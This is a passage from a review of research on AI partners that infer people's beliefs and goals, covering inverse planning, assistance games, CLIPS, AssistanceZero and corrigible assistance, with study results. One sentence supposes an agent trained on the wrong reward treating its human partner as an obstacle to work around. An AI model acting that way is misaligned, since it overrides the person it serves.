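The maze models assume the person can see everything. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In its main example, a hungry student leaves an office and can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides a second parking space. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and returns to the Korean one. Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and wrongly thought a Mexican truck was behind the building, although no Mexican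 truck ever appears.

To reach that conclusion, the model adds two stages before the planner. The first computes what the student can see from each position, and the second updates the student's beliefs about where the trucks are. The planner then chooses steps that make sense given those beliefs and the student's taste in food. The observer applies Bayes' rule to the whole chain to get a joint posterior, which assigns a probability to each combination of belief and desire. The observer has to infer beliefs and desires together because walking past the Korean truck is evidence of a taste for Mexican food only if the student thought they might find a Mexican truck.

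Sixteen participants rated the beliefs and desires of students in 73 scenarios of this kind. The model's inferences correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the student always knows where the trucks are correlated at 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. A version in which walking takes no effort did about as badly.

Simple cues again did better than one might expect. A rule that converts the direction of movement directly into ratings scored 0.77 for beliefs, as good as the full model, but only 0.62 for desires. Its score on beliefs is partly due to the researchers fitting ten weights to the human ratings.

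A second experiment distinguished the full model from the movement rule more clearly. Participants could no longer see the food carts and had to infer each cart's location from the path of someone who could. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule, even with 48 weights fitted to the new task.

The first experiment's figures should be read with caution for two reasons. First, the researchers left out five of their 78 scenarios because these did not fit the assumption of a rational agent, so they tested the model only where its main assumption held. Second, the model matched people's ratings of desires by distinguishing seven broad types of scenario, such as those in which the agent turned back after looking behind the building. Within each type, its predictions about desires had almost no relation to the differences in people's ratings.

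### Bayesian Delegation

Unlike an observer, a partner has to act as well as infer intentions, and its actions change what the other person will do. Wang and colleagues' salad-making agents handle this with Bayesian Delegation, a method that uses inverse planning.

The agent first lists the sub-tasks the team could do now, such as chopping the tomato or chopping the lettuce. It then lists every allocation, or way of assigning the cooks to those sub-tasks. With two cooks and two sub-tasks, there are four allocations. The cooks can split the sub-tasks in two ways, or both can work on the tomato, or both on the lettuce. Including shared sub-tasks matters in a kitchen where one cook can reach the tomatoes and only the other can reach the knife.

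The agent gives an allocation a higher prior if the team could complete its sub-tasks more quickly, and a prior of zero if it includes a sub-task that nobody can start yet. It resets these priors whenever a sub-task is finished or a new one becomes possible.

After each move, the agent uses the softmax formula to calculate how likely each cook's action was under each allocation, and multiplies the results together. Suppose all four allocations start equally likely and beta is 1, as in the corridor. The partner takes one step towards the tomato while the agent takes one towards the lettuce. The probability of the allocation that matches both steps rises from 25 to 78 percent. The two allocations in which both cooks share a sub-task fall to about 10 percent each, and the reverse split falls to about 1 percent. Wang and colleagues set beta to 1.3, which would make each step shift the probabilities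 more.

The agent interprets its own behaviour as an outside observer would. It leaves its intentions out of the calculation and uses only what all the cooks could see. This helps the cooks reach similar beliefs, because they all work from the same evidence.

The agent then picks the most likely allocation and plans its part. If the cooks have different sub-tasks, it predicts the partner's path by assuming the partner plans as if everyone else were standing still, then finds its own best route around that path. If they share a sub-task, the agent works out the best joint plan as if a single controller moved both cooks, and carries out its own half. Agents discovered how to pass food across a counter this way, without being instructed to.

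One weakness is that an agent can't tell when it has done its half of a shared sub-task and the rest is up to its partner. For example, after putting a lettuce on the counter for its partner to chop, it can't tell that it should move on to something else.

### How much the inference contributes

Wang and colleagues compared the method with four simpler agents in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with 20 runs of each. The fixed-beliefs agent has the same prior and planner but never updates its beliefs in response to what others do. The uniform-prior agent updates its beliefs but starts by treating all possible allocations as equally likely. The divide-and-conquer agent never considers sharing a sub-task. The greedy agent ignores its partners and does whatever it can finish soonest. The table shows the average number of time steps that a team of identical agents took. Games ended at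 100 steps if the dish was still not ready.

| Agent | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Uniform prior | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two cooks, Bayesian Delegation takes about half as long as the greedy agent. But the fixed-beliefs agent gets 94 percent of that improvement without learning anything from its partner's movements. Updating beliefs from those movements saves only another 2.3 steps. It matters more with three cooks, where it saves 6.8 steps, or about a sixth of the total improvement.

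Most of the agent's performance comes from its prior and its planner. With two cooks, replacing the informed prior with a uniform one adds 15 steps, and removing shared sub-tasks adds 36. The second increase is partly due to the choice of kitchens. In three of the nine combinations, a counter divides the room completely, and agents that cannot plan to share a sub-task fail because they never pass food across. The divide-and-conquer agent updates its beliefs but does no better than the greedy one, so updating is of little use to an agent that cannot plan the right kind of cooperation.

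The prior is probably so effective partly because identical agents calculate nearly the same one from the same kitchen. They can agree on who does what before either has moved, much as self-play partners agree on a convention. A person may think a different division of the work is obvious.

The averages also hide some situations where updating is essential. Two cooks on opposite sides of a full divider can assemble a salad in three orders, and they have to settle on the same one. Agents that never updated often got stuck, one holding a plate and the other the lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down. Agents with Bayesian Delegation could break the deadlock by giving way.

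### Partners of a different kind

Updating ought to matter more when the partner works differently, and Wang and colleagues also paired each type of agent with the other types. In these mixed pairs, Bayesian Delegation took an average of 48.3 steps, against 48.8 for the uniform-prior agent and 50.0 for the fixed-beliefs agent. Those differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The averages are also not quite comparable, because each leaves out pairs of the same type, so Bayesian Delegation's average excludes games with the best partner, another Bayesian Delegation agent.

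Comparing agents paired with the same partner is fairer. With a greedy partner, Bayesian Delegation took 58.9 steps and the fixed-beliefs agent took 63.3, which suggests that watching the partner helps when the partner is uncooperative. With a divide-and-conquer partner, the gap was only about one step.

The uniform-prior agents provide the best sign that the inference works. A pair of them took 49.8 steps, because neither initially had a reason to favour one plan. When one of them worked with a fixed-beliefs agent, which never adapts, the pair took 38.0 steps. The uniform-prior agent presumably worked out its partner's plan by watching and then adapted to it.

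All these partners were programs that shared the same list of sub-tasks and the same kind of planner, which makes their intentions much easier to infer than a stranger's. No person cooked with any of the agents, but Wang and colleagues did show people six short scenes of two agents cooking and ask them to judge who was doing what as each scene unfolded. They analysed the answers of 45 people, who each made 51 judgements.

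Bayesian Delegation's beliefs correlated at 0.78 with people's average answers. The uniform-prior and fixed-beliefs agents each reached 0.69, and the greedy agent 0.17. Removing belief updating lowered the correlation as much as removing the prior did, whereas the prior had mattered far more to performance in the kitchen. An agent can evidently cook almost as fast without following its partner's intentions the way a human observer would. Wang and colleagues chose beta to fit these same human judgements, which inflates the result a little, though beta was their only adjustable parameter.

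### Habit, common ground and simple rules

Some cognitive scientists doubt that people usually coordinate by inferring one another's mental states. Modelling another person takes effort, often goes wrong, and often seems unnecessary. Drivers pass each other safely because everyone keeps to the same side of the road, and few consider what the others believe about traffic rules. The psychologist Herbert Clark called this kind of shared knowledge common ground, meaning knowledge that each person has and is aware the other has too. On Clark's account, people normally rely on common ground and start to reason about someone's mind only when something unexpected happens, such as a car coming the wrong way.

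In *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (2024), Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn simulated this idea. Two artificial players share a deck of 98 cards and try to play as many as possible onto four piles, two counting up and two counting down, without showing each other their hands. Each player tracks how readily the other plays extra cards and adjusts to match. When a player detects that its partner's behaviour has stopped changing and its own adjustments no longer raise the score, it assumes common ground and stops adjusting.

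Pairs that reached this point together kept scoring between 87 and 90 cards, although neither player was modelling the other any more. But sometimes one player stopped modelling its partner while the partner was still changing. The pair then drifted back towards selfish play, and drifted faster if both players had made this mistake. The only remedy was to start modelling each other again.

This supports both sides to some extent. Common ground can replace continuous inference once the players have it, but they had to watch each other to establish and repair it. The evidence is limited because no people took part and the players' "theory of mind" only adjusted a number for eagerness, without representing beliefs or goals.

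The rules that did so well in the maze and food-truck studies support the objection more directly. If looking at someone's latest move gives nearly the same answer as a full calculation, a person has little reason to do the calculation. Defenders of inverse planning can point to cases where the rules fail, such as the unused gap in the wall and the hidden food carts. Baker and colleagues also had to fit the movement rule separately to each experiment, while the structure of their Bayesian model stayed the same.

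They also reply that their theory describes the conclusions people reach and leaves open how they reach them. People might, for example, guess someone's desires first and use those to infer the person's beliefs, instead of weighing every combination at once. This answers the objection that nobody does so much arithmetic in everyday life. But it also makes the theory less informative about the dispute, since a person who used a good shortcut would give the same answers as one who reasoned about minds.

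The two sides may be describing different stages of the same collaboration. *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines* (Collins, Wong and colleagues, 2026) lists mental models of partners, common ground and joint plans as things cognitive scientists have studied in people who work together. Wang and colleagues expect norms and conventions to become important in larger teams, where inferring everyone's intentions would be harder.

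For a machine, the practical test is whether predicting a person improves the team's results. Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez tested this with 194 people in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (2025). Each person played a medic or a firefighter, and an artificial agent played the other role. In each of 90 rounds, both chose one of two rooms in a burning building. Sometimes they would rescue more victims by going together and sometimes by splitting up. One kind of agent learned only from its own choices and their results. Another first predicted which room the person would choose, then picked the best room for itself given that prediction.

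In simulations, the predicting agent had done well when paired with the simpler agent, but it had no advantage over that agent when working with people. On a scale from the worst possible result to the best, teams scored 0.64 with the predicting agent and 0.65 with the simpler one. A reference partner that played optimally reached 0.86, so both agents had plenty of room to improve.

The predictions were probably too inaccurate to be useful. Even at the end, the model of the person predicted the right room at most 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After the experiment, Seow and colleagues adjusted the model to fit each individual, and its accuracy reached 80 percent within the first 15 rounds. Simulated teams with these adjusted models recovered some of the expected advantage.

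The study did not test inverse planning. Its agent predicted choices by simulating how a person learns from remembered outcomes, and participants could not see what their partner had chosen, so they could not adapt to it. But an inverse-planning agent also depends on accurate predictions, and a partner's habits could make those predictions worse. A cook who always walks clockwise around the kitchen will sometimes step away from the tomato they want, and the agent will count each such step as evidence that they want something else.

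## Helping a person whose goal is unknown

In the standard Overcooked kitchen, an agent knows that the team wants soup even when it misreads its partner, but a household robot may not know whether the person is making soup, making salad or clearing the table. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this kind of problem, called an assistance game.

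### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal, written θ, which only the person knows. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and has to infer the actual goal from what the person does. Its objective is always to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and should learn that the person wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself.

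The best assistant for a given model of how people behave has the policy

$$\pi_R^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_R}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\,J_{\theta}(\pi_H^{\theta}, \pi_R)\,\right]$$

Here π_H^θ is the policy of a person with goal θ, J_θ is the expected total reward when θ is the goal, and 𝔼_θ is the average over possible goals. In the formula for population training, the partners had different policies but the same J, whereas in this one J depends on the partner's goal.

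Training with partners that differ only in their habits therefore can't teach an agent to assist, which is why the Fictitious Co-Play agent trained on onion soup spoiled its partner's tomato soup. The partners must have different goals, and the agent must be rewarded for achieving the goal of whichever partner it is with. An agent rewarded only for onion soup will treat a partner that keeps using tomatoes as an obstacle, and may learn to work around it.

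*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes zero-shot coordination as a problem of pure common interest. The players in an assistance game also share an interest, but one of them does not know what it is. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) notes that earlier work on cooperating with imperfect human partners assumed the machine knows the reward.

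Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's choice depends only on the current situation and its posterior over goals, so it can forget everything else. The proof assumes that the person and the assistant could agree on their policies before the game. It does not specify how the assistant stores the posterior, which could be a list of probabilities or something equivalent in a network's memory.

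Sharing a reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, but the robot might then make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that they value the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

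Finding the best pair of policies is hard, however. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation needed by an exponential factor, which made larger problems solvable, but the general problem remains hard. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated game in which the goal can change every round and the players start with no agreed meaning for their actions. They give efficient learning rules that, over many rounds, earn at least about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The 63 percent guarantee requires the person to follow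 one of the learning rules.

A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a model of how people behave and looking for a good way for the assistant to respond to it, but the model's accuracy then limits how well the assistant can help real people.

### CLIPS: inferring plans from actions and words

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, an assistant that learns from what people say as well as what they do. People often give instructions that make sense only in context. Someone who asks for "the red key" when there are three expects the listener to see which one they need.

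CLIPS begins with a list of possible goals. For each one, a planner works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant. CLIPS assumes that the person has made such a plan too and expects the assistant to do its share. The softmax formula from inverse planning then gives the probability of each action under each plan. CLIPS tries 33 values of the rationality parameter, between 1/8 and 32, and gives more weight to those that fit the person's behaviour.

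The model of speech also starts from the plan. It assumes the person looks a few steps ahead, picks out the important actions, such as collecting a key or unlocking a door, and mentions up to three of them (four in the household tasks described below). CLIPS lists the commands the person might give under each plan. Given a few examples of commands paired with everyday sentences, a language model then calculates how likely the person's actual words would be for each command. If the plan for reaching the yellow gem needs a red key, the person is much more likely to say "Can you pass me the red key?" under that plan than under one that needs only a blue key.

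CLIPS combines the two kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule. Leaving out terms that do not help to distinguish between goals, the calculation is

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g, \pi)\ \prod_{t} P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\ P(a^{h}_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

where g is a goal, π is a joint plan for reaching it, s_t is the situation at step t, u_t is what the person says, and a^h_t is what the person does.

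Finally, CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. For each action, it works out the cost of the rest of the task under each plan, then averages these costs, giving more weight to likelier plans. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red door to be opened. There are two red doors, and only one leads to both of the gems that the person might want. CLIPS opens that door, so it can help without having settled on a goal.

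### Why the assistant ignores its own actions

The formula includes the person's actions but not the assistant's. Suppose the person wants either a blue gem or a green one. In the joint plan for the blue gem, the assistant fetches a key, so the probability that it stands still on any given turn is only 10 percent. In the plan for the green gem, which needs no help, that probability is 90 percent. If the assistant stood still for three turns and counted this as evidence, the odds would shift by a factor of 729 towards the green gem. It would conclude that the person needs no help and keep standing still, although the person had done nothing to suggest that they wanted the green gem.

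An assistant that does not know the goal cannot learn it from its own behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues express this with the "do" operator, a notation from the study of causation that marks an action as brought about by the agent itself. An outside observer watching two people work together should infer the goal from both people's actions, but a participant should infer it only from the other person's.

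They point out that earlier methods for cooperating agents, including Wang and colleagues' Bayesian Delegation, make the outside observer's calculation. That calculation is easier to defend in Wang and colleagues' kitchen, where the cooks are trying to settle on a division of labour and each cook's moves help to settle it. But in an assistance game, the person's goal is fixed before the assistant does anything.

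### Testing CLIPS

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used two sets of problems. In the 30 problems of *Doors, Keys & Gems*, a person in a grid of rooms wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and gives one instruction. The 25 problems in *VirtualHome*, a simulated household, have 6 to 12 possible goals, such as setting the table for three. In one problem, the person puts out three plates and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out that it should bring three of each.

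The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only the person's words or only their actions. They also tested a literal assistant, which carried out the instruction without considering the goal, and GPT-4V, an early language model that could interpret images. The goal columns in the table give the average probability assigned to the person's true goal. Plan length is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means 26 percent longer.

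| Method | True goal, gems | True goal, household | Plan length, gems | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Literal | – | – | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |

Guessing among four gems would give 0.25, so inverse planning from actions alone was hardly better than guessing. This is partly because the researchers varied how much the actions and the instruction each revealed about the goal. Still, an assistant that can only watch is clearly at a disadvantage when one sentence would identify the goal. GPT-4V's poor result is weak evidence about current language models.

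One hundred people each judged 15 of the gem problems, choosing the gems the person in the problem might want and saying how the assistant should help. CLIPS's inferences about goals had a correlation of 0.93 with the participants' average answers, and its choices of how to help had a correlation of 0.96. The correlations for a typical participant were lower, at 0.85 for goals and 0.87 for help. CLIPS also gave the true goal a higher probability than the participants did (0.74 against 0.67).

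The participants judged the problems but received no help from CLIPS. In the tests of plan length, a program played the person, following a joint plan and stopping cooperation only when the assistant was clearly not helping. So the results show that CLIPS interprets behaviour much as people do, and that it saves time for someone who plans the way it assumes.

CLIPS also gives no value to asking a question. It chooses actions by averaging the scores of plans that each treat the goal as known, so it ignores what an action might reveal. And it has to consider every goal on its list, which is easy with 12 goals but impossible with millions.

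### AssistanceZero: learning to predict the goal

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, chose a task with more than 10^400 possible goals, far too many to list. A person builds a house in a version of the video game *Minecraft*, in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high. The person can see a transparent blueprint of the finished house, but the assistant can't. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each wrong change. The assistant trains on one set of houses and then has to help with others.

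The researchers first tested whether training alone could produce goal inference, using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. They paired a network with a simulated person, gave it a new house in each game and rewarded it with the shared score. The simulated person needed about 200 actions to build 71 percent of the house alone, and about as many with the PPO assistant, which contributed nothing. After much adjustment, the best PPO assistant built 7 percent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues think the score was too noisy to learn from because it depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's. They also think the assistant learned to place almost no blocks because most of the ones it placed early in training were wrong.

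AssistanceZero splits the problem into predicting the goal and deciding what to do. It uses one network with a memory of the game so far and four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the future score
- a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house
- a prediction of the person's next action

The third output is the goal predictor. The training program has access to the real blueprint, so it can correct the network whenever the network gives the right block a low probability. The network learns to predict the blueprint from the person's behaviour without applying Bayes' rule.

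The assistant uses these predictions in a tree search, which tries out possible futures before choosing an action. At each step of an imagined future, the search picks an action for the assistant and draws one for the person from the network's prediction. The assistant does not know the goal, so it estimates the score by averaging over the predicted goals. If the network gives a 70 percent chance that a location should hold a stone block and a 30 percent chance that it should stay empty, placing stone there scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. The search repeats this many times and favours the actions that lead to the best futures. Training then adjusts the network to choose those actions directly.

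With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well without search during testing. PPO had still performed poorly when it was also trained to predict the goal. This suggests that the benefit came from planning with the predictions during training, rather than just from having them or from extra computation during the game. In a smaller test, a version without memory contributed nothing, as expected if the assistant has to work out the goal from the person's earlier moves.

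### The simulated people

An assistant trained in simulation needs a simulated person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two learned to build houses by maximising the score. Three learned to copy people from recordings of 18 games played by five people. The other three combined copying with search, starting from what a person would probably do and then favouring moves that helped to complete the house. The table compares one model of each kind with real people building alone. A lower prediction error means the model predicted real people's actions better.

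| Model | Prediction error | House done after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises score (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Copies recordings | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Copies and searches | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The score-maximising model was much too fast and predicted people's actions badly, even though its training encouraged some randomness to approximate the softmax model of human choice. This is a reason for caution about inverse planning, which often relies on the softmax model. The copying model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The combined model predicted actions almost as well as the copying model and worked at about the right speed. Assistants trained with combined models did best overall when the researchers paired them with the other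 simulated people.

AssistanceZero therefore combines the two approaches. It learns from games with artificial partners, as a population-trained agent does, but it also keeps probabilities for what the person wants and uses them to plan, as an inverse planner does. In Fictitious Co-Play, the training partners have different habits but the same goal, whereas the final AssistanceZero agent trained with a single model of human behaviour that had a different house to build in each game.

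### Results with real people

In simulated games with the combined model, the final assistant built 26 percent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated an expert human helper built 3 percent and saved the person four actions.

Sixteen people then built the same house five times each. After one practice build, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it put blocks in the wrong place, a person could remove one or two and it would remove the rest.

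This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from simulated partners to infer complex goals and then help real people. The comparison with imitation is less informative, because the imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded games of expert help. The study did not include an assistant that used Bayes' rule. All the goals were houses from one collection, so AssistanceZero could learn in advance what houses tend to look like, but nothing in its training would help it recognise that someone was building a bridge.

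### Goals that nobody has listed

Language models can propose goals without a fixed list, as in *MindZero*. During training, a planner or another language model calculates how likely the person's actions would be under each proposed goal. The proposing model gets a higher reward when it assigns high probabilities to goals that explain the actions well, with a bonus for keeping several possibilities open. This training doesn't require labels of the person's true goal. After training, the model proposes goals without the planner.

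*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The assistant uses a particle filter to keep a limited set of weighted guesses about the person's goal, such as opening the oven, and to replace them as the situation changes. Earlier systems of this kind usually fixed the list of goals at the start.

To make the list, a language model reads a description of the scene and produces many separate suggestions. The program groups those that mean the same thing. It stops collecting suggestions when at most 5 percent have come up only once, a sign that few likely goals are missing. It then drops the goals suggested only once. A goal's starting weight is its share of the remaining suggestions, so the language model in effect provides the prior.

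The joystick then provides the evidence:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i\, e^{\beta\,(\text{sim}_i + 1)}$$

Here w_i is the weight of goal i, and sim_i measures how well the person's steering matches the movement the robot would make for that goal. sim_i is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With beta = 1, a push straight towards the sponge and at right angles to the direction of the oven multiplies the odds of the sponge over the oven by 2.7. This is the same softmax likelihood as before, but it uses the direction of movement instead of a plan's value.

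When a goal's weight passes 0.8, the robot starts to help, but it contributes only 10 percent of the movement command and the person contributes the rest. No weight can exceed 0.95, which makes it easier for the robot to recover from a wrong guess. If the person steers away from every goal on the list, the robot returns full control, and the language model uses this information in its next suggestions.

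Of the 12 people who tried the particle-filter system on household tasks at a table, 11 preferred it to the three alternatives, and the other preferred steering without help. The alternatives included CASPER, which also predicts goals with a language model but then takes over completely, and SAPS, a pretrained robot model that participants told their goal aloud. With the particle filter, people succeeded about as often as they did by steering alone and took about as long, but they spent less of that time steering. The participants were mostly students in their early twenties, and people who depend on a robot arm might judge the system differently.

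In one scene, the robot had no ready-made skills for the tasks. The person did all the steering the first time, and a language model used the recording to write a program for the movement. Every participant succeeded by the third attempt, though some of the improvement may have come from their own practice.

Asking people what they want would often be simpler. In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the person states the goal aloud and a pretrained model moves the robot. Bayes' rule is used only to infer what movement the person intends when they take over the joystick to grasp or release something. But knowing the goal is not enough to be helpful. In Fu and colleagues' study, eight of the 12 participants ranked SAPS last even though they had told it what they wanted, and some complained that it resisted their steering.

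### Actions that are meant to inform

CLIPS assumes that people speak to inform the assistant but act only to complete the task. In the paperclip example, the person also acted to inform. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) designed an assistant that expects people to do this. They call the person's behaviour pedagogic because it is partly meant to teach, and the assistant's interpretation pragmatic because it takes the teaching into account.

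In one simulation, a person wants soup, but the robot believes they want salad, which needs spinach. The person waits instead of adding spinach. An ordinary inverse planner interprets every action as if the robot already knew the goal, and it fails to correct its mistake. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so the person probably wants soup.

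With four recipes and beta = 5, teams of a pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot made the right meal 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for teams in which neither allowed for teaching. With beta = 1, the figures were 29 and 24 percent, so the method needs a person who chooses fairly reliably. The people were simulated and behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot assumed.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that ordinary inverse planning can leave a person with no way to correct the assistant. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A short shape needs both new blocks at the side. A tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the person wants the short shape, and the person does want it and puts a block at the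 side. Someone who wanted the short shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for the short shape, its new probability is

$$b^{+} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

which is 33 percent. The robot still favours the tall shape and puts its block on top. If the person had put a block on top instead, they would have ruined the short shape themselves. Whenever b starts below one third, the person can't get the short shape, however reliably they choose.

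A pragmatic robot also imagines a person who knows how the ordinary robot interprets actions. If that person wanted the tall shape, they would put their block on top, because that would leave the ordinary robot certain of the goal. The pragmatic robot therefore takes a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the short shape. With a person who chooses perfectly, the probability it assigns to the short shape rises to 100 percent, whatever it was before.

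The signal doesn't hurt the person's performance, since they can build the tall shape in either order. Lazarski and Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal and no signal hurts performance, this short chain of reasoning leads to the best possible teamwork. The computation is no harder than planning with a known goal. Many tasks do not meet these conditions, for example because one action is the best signal for two goals.

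The method also reintroduces the problem of conventions. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person can press a red or blue button to request a red or blue object. Matching the colours works, but so does swapping them, provided both partners do it. Lazarski and Fisac's robot chooses a convention by starting from what a person would do alone. That starting point seems natural, but a person may not go through the same steps as the robot.

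Other researchers have objected that wrong assumptions about people harm a pragmatic assistant's performance more. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot still responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control. The block example suggests that a pragmatic robot can also succeed less often. Suppose 20 percent of people want the short shape, as the robot assumes. The ordinary robot then succeeds with the 80 percent who want the tall one. If nobody signals deliberately, half of those people will still put a block at the side, and the pragmatic robot will misinterpret the move, so it succeeds with only 60 percent of people overall. It does better than the ordinary robot only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape deliberately signal it. Neither study involved real people, so neither shows how many would.

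## Whether training with diverse partners produces a partner model

AssistanceZero could learn from the real blueprint during training, but an agent that trains with a population of partners usually has no such information. It observes its partner and receives a score, but isn't told which partner it has. It may still develop an implicit partner model, which is information about the partner that the network holds in its memory without having been explicitly trained to represent it. Perfect training would in theory produce such a model whenever one helped to raise the score, but actual training often falls short of this.

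### The ideal case

Suppose every training partner belongs to one of several types, such as cooks who fetch onions and cooks who carry plates. At the start of each game, the training program draws type k with probability p(k). The agent never learns the type, but it can remember the game so far. If a partner's choices depend only on the current state of the kitchen, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the partner is of type k:

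$$P(k \mid h_t) \propto p(k)\ \prod_{i<t} \pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here h_t is the history of the game up to step t, a_i is the partner's action at step i in state s_i, and π_k(a_i | s_i) is the probability that type k would take that action. The agent's own actions drop out of the calculation, as they do in CLIPS, because the agent chose them without knowing the partner's type.

Now suppose the agent is considering a plan c for the rest of the game, which can include reactions to whatever the partner does next. If V_k(s_t, c) is the score the plan would earn on average with type k, its expected score is

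$$\sum_k P(k \mid h_t)\ V_k(s_t, c)$$

The past affects this sum only through the current state (including the time left) and the posterior. If two games have reached the same state with the same posterior, the same plan is best in both. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to define the best possible agent for a given mix of partners. It also allows for partners with memories. The agent then has to estimate both its partner's fixed character and its partner's mental state, which changes during the game.

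Population training maximises the average score over these same random draws of partners. If it succeeded completely, the agent would act as though it applied Bayes' rule with the population as its prior. An agent trained with nine onion fetchers and one plate carrier would start each game acting as if its partner were probably an onion fetcher. Picking difficult partners more often, as Zhao and colleagues do, changes that prior. A stranger who resembles none of the training partners causes the same problem as a goal missing from an explicit model's list, because the posterior gives no probability to types outside the prior.

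The argument shows less than it may seem to. The types are ways of behaving, so a posterior over them contains no information about goals unless the training partners have different goals. The agent also has no reason to distinguish two types that call for the same response. Nor does the argument establish what form the memory takes. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe the memory of a well-trained network as a machine that keeps only the summary of past data needed for its decisions.

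In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether real networks come close to this ideal. They chose 14 small tasks whose best solution they could calculate. Ten involved predicting the next observation, and four involved choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. For slot machines that either pay or don't, the best player needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each. After training on many random versions of each task, networks with memory behaved almost identically to the calculated solution.

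The researchers also examined the networks' memory and could accurately translate it into the counts that the best player would keep. Translating those counts back into a network's memory worked less well, probably because the networks stored more information than they needed. For example, a network might end up in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, although the order makes no difference to the prediction.

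These tasks lasted 20 steps and had no partner. Mikulik and colleagues say the result holds only if the network can represent the best policy and training reaches it. They warn that either condition can fail in more complex tasks.

### Why training can stop short

A small example shows how training can miss the best policy. Partners come in two equally common types, A and B. A specialist earns 10 with the type it suits and 2 with the other, while a generalist earns 7 with both. If p is the probability that the partner is type A, the specialist for A earns 2 + 8p on average. At even odds this is 6, so the generalist is better, but the specialist is better once p exceeds 0.625.

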